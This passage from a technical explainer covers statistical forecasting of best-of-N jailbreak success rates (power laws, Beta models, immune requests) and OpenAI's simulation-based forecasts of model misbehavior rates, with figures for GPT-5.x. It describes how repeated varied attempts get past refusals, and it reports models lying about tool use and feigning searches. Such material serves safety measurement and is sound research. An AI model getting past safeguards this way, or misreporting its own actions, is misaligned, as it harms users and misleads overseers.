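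One way around this would be to choose a distribution so broad that it covers every query a user might send. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting models that behave well only in training. A simple inequality shows what such a test could establish. If no query is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test distribution, then

failure rate in deployment ≤ c × failure rate in the test distribution

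A very low test rate would be strong evidence of safety if c were modest, but c is enormous for a very broad distribution. If a test draws each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular 40-token sentence has a probability of about one in 10^188. A model that failed only on that sentence would have the same tiny failure rate in the test, but it would fail every time a user sent the sentence. Wu and Hilton's experiments went only as low as one in 10^9.

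The alternative is to sample queries that are closer to real use. OpenAI's replay method samples past conversations, but it mostly counts failures directly, so it cannot measure the rarest ones. Xun and colleagues note that a language model that simulates users could supply the prompts, and a rare-event sampler could then search for rare combinations of prompts and responses. The resulting failure rate would apply to real use only to the extent that the simulated users resemble real ones.

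## Why does success over repeated attempts often look like a power law?

A failure rate for random queries doesn't account for people who try again after a refusal. In a best-of-N attack, someone sends up to N randomly varied versions of a refused request and succeeds if any of them works. The attack success rate, ASR@N, is the share of requests in a set that succeed at least once in N attempts. Measuring it directly with 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests can take 1.59 million outputs for one model, so a developer would rather measure the first hundred or thousand attempts and extrapolate.

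### A straight line on logarithmic axes

The curve that later work tries to explain comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, up to 10,000 times with text, or 7,200 with images or audio, stopping at the first success. A language model judged the outputs, and the researchers checked every output it flagged by hand. With text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

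In a single run, a request may succeed early or late by luck. To smooth this out, the researchers simulated 100 runs by redrawing each request's recorded attempts at random, and averaged the results. They then fitted

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

with natural logarithms. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line:

log(−log ASR@N) = log a − b × log N

Linear regression gives a and b. The researchers spaced the values of N evenly on the logarithmic scale, so that the many points at large N would not dominate the fit, and left out the first five points. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of requests that resisted every attempt. At an ASR of 90%, for example, −log(ASR) is 0.105 and the resistant share is 0.10. The exponent b therefore measures how quickly the resistant share shrinks.

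*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists fitted values for text attacks on six models, with b ranging from 0.256 to 0.492. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a is 3.436 and b is 0.312, which gives an ASR of 44% at 100 attempts and 82% at 10,000, slightly above the measured values. GPT-4o has a similar a, 3.639, but a larger b, 0.395. If both fitted lines continued, GPT-4o would reach an ASR of 95% after about 50,000 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about 700,000.

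Hughes and colleagues tested how well the line forecasts later results by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to the end of the run. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, with an overall average of 4.6. Forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

This extrapolation is short, a factor of ten at most, and may have been easier than a developer's real task. As the paper describes the procedure, the simulated runs draw on each request's whole record, so the curve up to 1,000 attempts seems to contain information from later attempts. A developer who had made only 1,000 attempts would have a noisier curve to extend.

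### Exponential for one request, a power law for the set

Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that this slow decline is puzzling. If one request has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is

(1 − p)^N

The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with b = 0.312, the same tenfold increase in attempts would only halve it. The researchers checked individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues, along with 128 math problems that a family of small open models had tried repeatedly. Each request or problem followed its own exponential curve, but the averages across them followed power laws.

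Success over repeated attempts often looks like a power law because p differs from one request to another. In the made-up set of requests below, each group is half the size of the one above it and ten times harder.

| Chance per attempt | Requests | Unbroken after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 279 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 362 | 146 | 0 | 0 |
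| 0.001 | 200 | 198 | 181 | 74 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 0.00001 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.000001 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 1,575 | 1,014 | 501 | 239 | 107 |

Each group eventually shrinks exponentially, but by then most of the remaining requests belong to harder groups. The total remaining therefore roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. If all 1,575 requests had the set's average chance of success, 5.3% per attempt, only six or seven would remain after 100 attempts.

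The general result needs only calculus. Let f(p) be the density of p across requests, meaning how thickly requests are spread around each value. The average failure rate after N attempts is

F(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p from 0 to 1

For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/N. Only the density near zero matters. Suppose that it behaves there like C × p^(α−1), for some constants C and α. Then

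F(N) ≈ C × ∫ e^(−Np) p^(α−1) dp

Substituting u = Np takes all the dependence on N outside the integral:

F(N) ≈ C × N^(−α) × ∫ e^(−u) u^(α−1) du = C × Γ(α) × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The failure rate falls as a power of N, with exponent α. When α is smaller, more requests have p near zero and the failure rate falls more slowly. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(N + 1).

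Schaeffer and colleagues prove this result. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law at large N, the density must have this shape near zero. When no request is very hard, the power law disappears, which is how they explain why ASR rises unusually fast for Llama 3 8B.

The theorem does not explain why p should have such a distribution. The researchers conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include tasks with a wide spread of difficulty, and that people are more likely to write about a pattern as striking as a power law. If the first conjecture is right, the exponent depends partly on the set of requests. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this. Requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard on others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. A developer could make a model's curve flatter just by adding very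 hard requests to the test.

### Fitting the chances instead of the curve

If the distribution of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate that distribution and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues' estimator works this way. The tester makes the same number of attempts on every request and counts the successes. With 1,000 attempts, most requests with p well below 1 in 1,000 will have no successes. The tester can't use the count to distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, but can see how many requests are in that lowest range.

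The tester then divides the possible values of p into ranges and chooses a flexible family of distributions, such as a rescaled Beta distribution. From this family, the tester picks the distribution that makes the observed number of requests in each range, including the lowest, most probable. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution gives a forecast for any N, and the distribution's shape near p = 0 gives the power law's exponent.

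On synthetic data with a known exponent, this estimator's relative error was about a tenth that of a line fitted to the curve, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. There was no such test on real attacks. With all the real data, the two methods agreed closely for the math problems and less closely for the attacks.

They suspect the difference arises because Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success. Stopping there biases a simple success rate upward. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the tester divides one success by the number of attempts it took, the result averages 4.7%.

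Several of the same researchers later found a flaw in the estimator. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that dividing p into ranges puts too much weight near zero, which makes forecasts for large N too low. Their replacement skips the ranges and calculates the probability of each request's exact count of successes, assuming p follows a Beta distribution and treating zero like any other count.

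Kazdan and colleagues tested their estimator on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and on math and programming problems, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the truth. Its forecasts from a total of 10,000 attempts, or 50 to 100 per problem, were more accurate than those from the older estimator or a fitted line. The fitted line often predicted success rates above 100%. This is little evidence against the curve of Hughes and colleagues, however, because Kazdan and colleagues describe a line in which the success rate itself is a power of N, while the formula −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) can never give more than 100%.

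Their method also chooses which request to try next. It always picks one with the fewest successes so far, because easy requests provide almost no information about success at large N. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best allocation gives the most attempts to requests whose chance of success is about 1/(2N). On the real datasets, they could not separate the benefit of their method's allocation from the benefit of the better fit.

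### The Beta model in numbers

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same model and turn it into a short formula. They assume that p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, with density proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The average chance of success on one attempt is α/(α + β). After N attempts,

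ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

and for large N this is close to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Take Beta(0.5, 10), for which Γ(10.5)/Γ(10) is about 3.12. The large-N formula is then 1 − 3.12/√N.

| Attempts | Exact ASR | Large-N formula | ASR if every request had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | −212% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 29.7% | 1.2% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 68.8% | 99.2% |
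| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.1% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 96.9% | 96.9% | Almost 100% |

The large-N formula is too inaccurate to use for a few attempts, but it is accurate to within 1.5 percentage points by 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues correct it for small N by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. Here the correction adds 9.75 to N, and the formula then gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 29.7% for ten.

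Progress slows because the easier requests succeed and drop out, while the remaining ones stay as hard as they were. Under the exact formula, among requests that have already failed N times, the chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + N). In the example, this chance is 1 in 21 at the start, 1 in 221 after 100 failures and about 1 in 2,000 after 1,000.

These numbers also show why the plot by Hughes and colleagues looks straight well before ASR approaches 100%. From 10 attempts onward, each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by a nearly constant factor of 3.3 to 3.4.

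The success rate on one attempt poorly predicts the rate over many attempts. Beta(0.1, 2) and Beta(0.5, 10) both have an average chance of success of about 4.8%, but after 1,000 attempts the ASR is 48% for the first and 90% for the second, because far more requests in the first have a chance of success close to zero. Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate on one attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth attempt.

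### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues' preferred forecast starts from the measured success rate after n attempts and uses the Beta fit only for the exponent:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, a measured success rate of 70.2% after 100 attempts gives a forecast of 90.6% after 1,000, while the true value is 90.2%. Starting from a measured value reduces some of the error if the true distribution is not quite a Beta distribution.

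The main test used the same 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the researchers forecast ASR@1000 for all twelve combinations. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The largest error was 6 points, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%.

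The baseline is easy to beat because it takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. In the Beta(0.5, 10) example, 30% of requests would have no successes in 100 attempts, and the baseline would forecast about 70% at every larger N. The fitted line of Hughes and colleagues is a better comparison. Feng and colleagues tested it as one of three versions of their method and found that the version with the measured starting point usually did best.

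Half of the twelve true values were above 97%, which leaves little room for error in percentage points. For one of Llama's combinations, the forecast was 96.4% and the true value was 98.7%, a difference of only 2.3 points, but the forecast share of resistant requests was 2.7 times the true share. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports an exponent that rises with N, which would produce this pattern.

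Forecasts remained accurate with smaller tests. The average error in forecasting ASR@1000 was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. For one combination, 10 attempts per request gave a forecast of 93.1% for ASR@50, and the true value was 93.3%.

The researchers also solved the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 95%. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The predictions are close, but none is far beyond the 200 attempts already made. Under the formula, risk grows slowly when α is small, because N^(−α) falls slowly, although the paper's text states the opposite.

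Most of these tests use the same requests to fit the model and to score it, so they show how well it predicts further attempts on known requests. New requests add uncertainty. When the researchers scored the model on all 159 requests, its average error was 1.7 points after fitting to all of them, 2.1 after fitting to 80, and 2.9 after fitting to 40.

Uncertainty in α would affect longer extrapolations more. In the Beta(0.5, 10) example, a tester who knew the exact chances of success for 159 randomly chosen requests would still have a 95% interval for α of about 0.41 to 0.59. Starting from a 70.2% success rate at 100 attempts, those limits give forecasts of 95.5% and 98.0% at 10,000 attempts. The corresponding shares of requests with no success, 4.5% and 2.0%, differ by a factor of more than two, and that factor grows with every further tenfold increase in attempts.

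### The most resistant requests and the most vulnerable

At large N, the requests with the lowest chance of success per attempt determine ASR@N, whereas worst-query risk, which the Gumbel-tail method forecasts, depends on the queries with the highest chance. Given the same test results, the Gumbel-tail method fits its line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities, while the exponent in the Beta model depends mostly on how many requests had few successes or none.

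The next table starts from Beta(0.5, 10) and changes one end of the distribution at a time. Each request is modeled as a single query with elicitation probability p.

| Change | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 | Worst-query risk among 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 96.9% | 0.54 |
| One request in 1,000 now has p = 0.99 | 70.2% | 96.9% | 0.99 |
| Every request with p below 0.001 now has p = 0 | 69.8% | 88.9% | 0.54 |

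Adding a few extremely vulnerable requests makes no visible difference to the success curve, because they would soon have succeeded anyway. Making the most resistant 11% of requests unbreakable leaves the worst-query risk unchanged but lowers ASR@10,000 by 8 points. It lowers ASR@100 by less than half a point, so a test of 100 attempts per request would probably miss the change.

An accurate forecast of ASR@N is therefore no evidence that a forecast of worst-query risk will be accurate, or vice versa. The tests by Feng and colleagues cannot substitute for the missing replications of Jones and colleagues' work on dangerous queries.

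Aggregate risk behaves differently from both. If each attempt uses a new random request instead of repeating an old one, Feng and colleagues show that the chance of at least one success is

1 − [β/(α + β)]^N

This probability depends only on the average chance of success per attempt. In the example, it exceeds 99% after 100 attempts, even though 30% of individual requests would still have no success after 100 attempts each.

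Success curves also hide differences between wordings of the same request, because the p in these models is an average over all the random variations. The same p can result whether every wording works occasionally or a few work every time. ASR@N is the same in both cases when each attempt uses a new variation, but worst-query risk is far higher in the second case. When Hughes and colleagues resampled text prompts that had worked once, the prompts produced harmful answers again about 30% of the time on average, so some wordings are evidently much more dangerous than a request's average suggests.

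## When do fitted attack curves mislead?

Two success curves can match over the first 100 attempts and still differ widely at 10,000. The Beta(0.5, 10) example assumes that every request has some chance of success, so its attack success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. Suppose instead that 10% of requests are immune, meaning no variation of them ever works, while the other 90% still follow Beta(0.5, 10). Each success rate is then nine tenths of what it was, so ASR@10,000 is about 87% instead of 97%, and the rate never exceeds 90% however many attempts are made.

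A tester who doesn't know about the immune requests sees only a slightly lower curve. A single Beta distribution with different parameters fits that curve almost perfectly up to 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Beta(0.5, 10) | Beta(0.5, 10) with 10% of requests immune | Beta(0.39, 8.7), none immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 29.7% | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
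| 1,000 | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 96.9% | 87.2% | 93.7% |
| 1 million | 99.7% | 89.7% | 99.0% |

The last two columns differ by less than one percentage point up to 100 attempts. By 10,000 attempts, the set with immune requests has twice as many unbroken requests (those with no success) as the single Beta distribution predicts.

In a test of 159 requests, both curves predict that about 59 would be unbroken after 100 attempts each. After 1,000 attempts, about 30 would remain if some requests are immune and 24 if none are, but chance alone can shift these counts by about four. The counts would be 24 and 16 after 3,000 attempts, and 20 and 10 after 10,000. To tell the two curves apart with reasonable confidence, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts per request, 30 times the original test. Adding requests instead is no easier, because at 100 attempts each the tester would need around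 2,000 requests or more, even using every request's exact number of successes.

No test can prove that a request is immune. If each request in the 10% had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding per attempt, fewer than one in ten would succeed within 10,000 attempts, but nearly all would within a million. A ceiling on the success rate is therefore an extrapolation too. Some researchers use curves that level off by design. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, for example, relates success to an attacker's computing resources with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then flattens.

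### When no request is very hard

A fitted curve overstates the danger when some requests are immune, and understates it when no requests are very resistant. Llama 3 8B is the best-known example of the second case. In data from Hughes and colleagues, its unbroken share, meaning the share of requests that had not yet succeeded, fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that all 159 requests had succeeded within the allowed attempts. They also show that, for one simple distribution in which every request's chance of success per attempt is at least a, the unbroken share after N attempts eventually falls in proportion to (1 − a)^N / N, which is close to exponential.

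The effect is large even in an otherwise ordinary-looking set. Suppose a tester removes every request whose chance of being broken on each attempt is below 1 in 1,000 from the Beta(0.5, 10) set. About 21% of the remaining requests would be unbroken after 100 attempts, 1.7% after 1,000, and fewer than one in a million after 10,000. A single Beta distribution fitted to the first 100 attempts would forecast 5% unbroken after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000. A developer relying on that forecast would wrongly believe that some requests were still safe.

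Still, 159 requests are too few to show that a model has no resistant requests. By the 3/m rule, even if none of the 159 are resistant, nearly 2% of requests in the wider population could be. A developer can therefore rely on the fast decline for those 159 requests, but not for requests in general.

A fitted curve can also fail to match the measured data when some requests are easy and others are nearly immune. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, fitted a Beta distribution plus an immune group to such a mix. The fit gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, but they had measured 67.0%, so they drew no conclusions about larger budgets. Any tester can make the same comparison. The forecast that Feng and colleagues prefer starts from the measured rate, so it hides this kind of misfit.

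### A crossover to exponential behavior

In 2026, two groups disagreed about what happens at large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that some curves start as power laws and then become exponential. Their formula for the unbroken share after N attempts is

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

for constants C, ν and μ. When μ is zero, this is the familiar power law. When μ is above zero, the exponential factor eventually takes over.

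The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero. If the safest request has at least a 0.1% chance of being broken per attempt, as in the set with the hardest requests removed, μ is about 0.001. The exponential factor then lowers the unbroken share by only a tenth at 100 attempts, which is easy to miss in a small test, but it lowers that share by a factor of 22,000 at 10,000 attempts.

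Halder and colleagues measured curves for Llama and OLMo models, with and without adversarial text added to the request. Success grew slowly, as a power law, without the added text, but adversarial text could bend the curves toward the exponential form. The bend was strong for Llama-3.2-3B, while the curve for GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed nearly straight under attack. They conclude that the form depends on how strong the attack is compared with the model's safety training. A simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets produces the same two forms. A weak attack in that model leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong one gives every request some minimum chance of success.

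Biroli argues that such a crossover can come from the size of the request set. The unbroken share for a set of 400 requests is an average of 400 exponential curves. Once nearly all the others have succeeded, only the hardest request matters, and the unbroken share becomes

(1 − p)^N / 400

where p is that request's chance per attempt. Every finite set without immune requests must end this way, whatever the model is like.

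To test this explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. Each subset followed the same curve at first, then became exponential when its own hardest request began to dominate. This change came later in larger subsets. If the exponential decline came from a minimum chance shared by all requests, adding requests should not have kept delaying it.

This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it does not refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli tested random variations rather than their adversarial text. Strong attacks might give every request a minimum chance of success. Repeating the subset test on Halder's data would help settle this. If the bend stayed at the same N as the set grew, it would probably be a property of the model and the attack.

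### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli also claims that there was never a true power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor, which is about 3 for an exponent of 0.5 and 100 for an exponent of 2. In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

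Part of that rise is expected, because a power law holds only at large N. The exponent of the Beta(0.5, 10) curve also starts near 0.1, but unlike Biroli's exponent, it then levels off at 0.5.

Biroli explains the rise with a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which particles escape over barriers of random height. The chance that one output is harmful is

p = e^(−A − h/T)

with a maximum of 1. Here A is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, h is a second barrier that changes with each random variation of its wording, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's outputs are. With A = 3, h = 2 and T = 1, the chance is e^(−5), or 0.7%.

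Five numbers describe a set of requests. Two are the average and spread of A, which follows a bell curve across requests. Two more are the average and spread of a quantity that determines how high the second barrier tends to be for each request. The fifth is the correlation between the two barriers.

With one output per variation, only each request's average chance of being broken matters. In Biroli's model, these averages are approximately log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). This distribution has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken falls more and more steeply on logarithmic axes.

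The choice of distribution can matter as much as immune requests do. Between 10 and 100 attempts, a log-normal curve with a median chance of 1.3% per attempt and a spread of 2 in the logarithm stays within three percentage points of the last two columns of the table. At 10,000 attempts it reaches 99%, while the single Beta reaches 94% and the set with immune requests reaches 87%. A careful tester might notice the difference at a single attempt, where the log-normal curve starts higher, at 7%.

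The fitted values also indicate how early one request can start to dominate. For Qwen2.5-3B, the typical chance of success was about 4.6% per attempt, and the spread was small. The hardest of 400 requests should have a chance of about 0.9%, so it would start to dominate after roughly 110 attempts. In Biroli's measurements, the change came at about 100 attempts.

### From 100 variations to 10,000

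Biroli tested the model's forecasts on two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The test used 100 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, with 300 outputs per variation. Biroli fitted the five numbers to these results and forecast the results of a separate run with 10,000 variations and one output each.

Beyond the fitted range, the forecast unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method of Feng and colleagues. When Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter definitions of harm, the new model's errors were at most a factor of 1.2, while a fitted power law was off by up to a factor of 20. When Biroli fitted the new model to half of the requests under the stricter labels, its forecasts for the other half were within a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the Beta method.

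However, the forecast used 30,000 outputs per request, not 100, because each of the 100 variations had 300 outputs. That is three times as many outputs as the run it predicted. The test shows that the model can extrapolate to new variations, but not that a developer could save money by using it.

The improvement also made little practical difference for the 3-billion-parameter model. The two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, when the share of requests still unbroken was below 1 in 1,000, or less than half a request in a set of 400. Beyond that point, the choice of method affects only whether the predicted success rate is 99.9% or slightly higher.

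A test at other temperatures gives separate support for the two barriers. Biroli used data from one temperature to predict results at four others. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller when the fixed barrier was kept independent of temperature than when temperature could affect both barriers. A curve fitted only to the number of attempts could not predict results at other temperatures.

All the experiments used open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters and requests in English. Biroli tried only two kinds of random variation: noise added to the model's internal representation of the text, and changes to individual characters. For each model, Biroli set the noise strength to produce success rates of about 1% to 5% per attempt, far above the rates that matter for a well-protected model. Neither the theory nor the independent-attempt model that Kazdan and colleagues use covers adaptive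 attacks, in which each attempt builds on earlier failures.

The choice of judge also affects how many requests appear to resist attack. In a human audit of outputs from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. Biroli's model treats these requests as very hard but breakable. They could equally be immune, which would cap the success rate near 89%.

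### Fitting counts instead of a curve

Some forecasting errors come from fitting a line to the averaged success curve, and Kazdan and colleagues explain why. For one request, the number of successes in 100 attempts determines the estimated chance of at least one success in N attempts for every N up to 100. The 100 points therefore contain a single piece of information, but ordinary regression treats them as independent. It also treats them as equally precise, although for a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the standard error after 100 attempts is 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 points at N = 100.

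A line can also mislead by fitting the wrong part of the data. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of an unbroken share that is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small term that falls slowly. A small test mostly measures the large term, even though the small one determines the result at large N. Immune requests are an extreme case because their term never falls. In the set with 10% immune requests, they are less than half of the unbroken requests until about 800 attempts.

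Fitting a distribution directly to each request's number of successes avoids the problems with correlated and unequal points. Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both take this approach. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, pools information across coding tasks in a similar way. The choice of distribution still matters. Kazdan and colleagues show that, even with unlimited attempts, their forecast settles on the best-fitting Beta curve, which may differ from the true curve. Their method also assumes that every request has some chance of succeeding.

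If a request fails on all m attempts, a tester knows only that its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/m, which statisticians call a censored observation. Counting that chance as zero puts a false ceiling on the fitted curve, while leaving the request out makes the model look more vulnerable than it is. When Biroli's analysis of Llama-3.1-8B left out requests with too few successes to fit individually, the typical chance per attempt appeared to rise from about 6% to 13%. It is better to keep requests that never succeeded in the fit, using the probability of m failures in a row for each.

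These requests are also the most useful ones to keep testing. Attempting each of 159 requests 10,000 times takes 1.59 million outputs. In the set with 10% immune requests, stopping each request at its first success would cut this to about 250,000 outputs, nearly two thirds of them for the immune requests. Kazdan and colleagues favor hard requests in a similar way and prove that this does not bias the fit, because the choice of the next request depends only on results already seen. In their simulations, this helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

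### Intervals and larger tests

A more flexible distribution can handle a mixture of easy and resistant requests. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) combine up to four Beta distributions, selecting the number with a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions, not on attacks. From ten trials per task, they forecast the average height of the success curve over 60 attempts with a mean error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for treating each observed success rate as the true one. Once they had about 40 trials per task, using the observed rates was more accurate. On the science questions with five trials each, selection by the criterion always resulted in a single Beta, so a small test may not justify adding a second.

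Tironi and colleagues also report 95% intervals for such forecasts. With 30 tasks and five trials per task, the intervals for 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide, and for all 20 models in that test they contained the value measured from 80 trials. But the intervals depend on the chosen family of curves being correct, so they do not cover the risk that, for example, some requests are immune.

Resampling the data, a common way to get an interval, can fail badly for success curves. Zhang and colleagues simulated tests with 100 requests and 100 attempts per request, where the true ASR@100 was 63.4%. They resampled both the requests and the attempts to get a 95% bootstrap interval, which contained the true value only 4% of the time. Resampling can remove a request's only success but can't add one to a request that had none, so the interval is too low.

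The most direct check is to compare the forecast with results from a larger test that were not used to fit or smooth the early curve. A developer who wants a forecast for 10,000 attempts can fit the first 100 and compare the forecast with results at 1,000 or more. Holding back some requests as well shows whether the forecast applies to new ones. A good match at 1,000 would still not rule out the 10% of immune requests in the example, since detecting them takes about 3,000 attempts per request. If several distributions pass the check, the developer can report all of their forecasts, which in this example range from 87% to 99% for 10,000 attempts.

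## How well do predicted rates match those seen after release?

Researchers checked the forecasts described so far against larger test sets, mostly made of artificial queries. OpenAI has compared forecasts with its models' behavior after public release. Unlike the Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues, OpenAI's replay method, deployment simulation, counts unwanted behaviors without extrapolating to rarer ones.

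To forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues started from ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They picked user messages at random, deleted everything after each one, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and language model judges with fixed instructions counted the known kinds. The resulting rates were the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same judges on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the rates. This method generates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users might react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

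The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the forecasts cover the other three. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The researchers used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic and chats with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

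### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. The researchers made this forecast by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models. They then compared its accuracy with that of Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. That test covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

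Three of the older test's six misses were ties, where it predicted no change because it found no failures involving extremism in any of the models. On the other ten large changes, simulation was right nine times and the older test seven times. On the 14 smaller changes, neither did much better than chance, with eight and nine correct. Only four of the 13 large changes involve GPT-5.4. The other nine come from forecasts that the researchers reconstructed after the models' release.

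A correct prediction can also depend on very few conversations. For one category, the simulated rate rose from 7.3 to 7.9 per 100,000 replies, about one extra case in 200,000, while the real rate rose from 7.2 to 12.3. In ten of the twelve correct predictions, the simulated change was smaller than the real one. Some of this gap comes from selecting the largest observed changes, since chance will have exaggerated some of them.

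### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5 for the forecast rates. Multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. If a behavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of 1.5 means the forecast was either 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

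| Behavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Bad luck in sampling cannot explain the miss, because 200,000 conversations would contain about three cases at the forecast rate and about 70 at the real one. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have produced an error of a factor of 3.2. Williams and colleagues acknowledge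 that such errors limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The errors also tended to be underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than a factor of 1.5, and none was too high by that much.

Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviors are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that roughly identifies the common ones will also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

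### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

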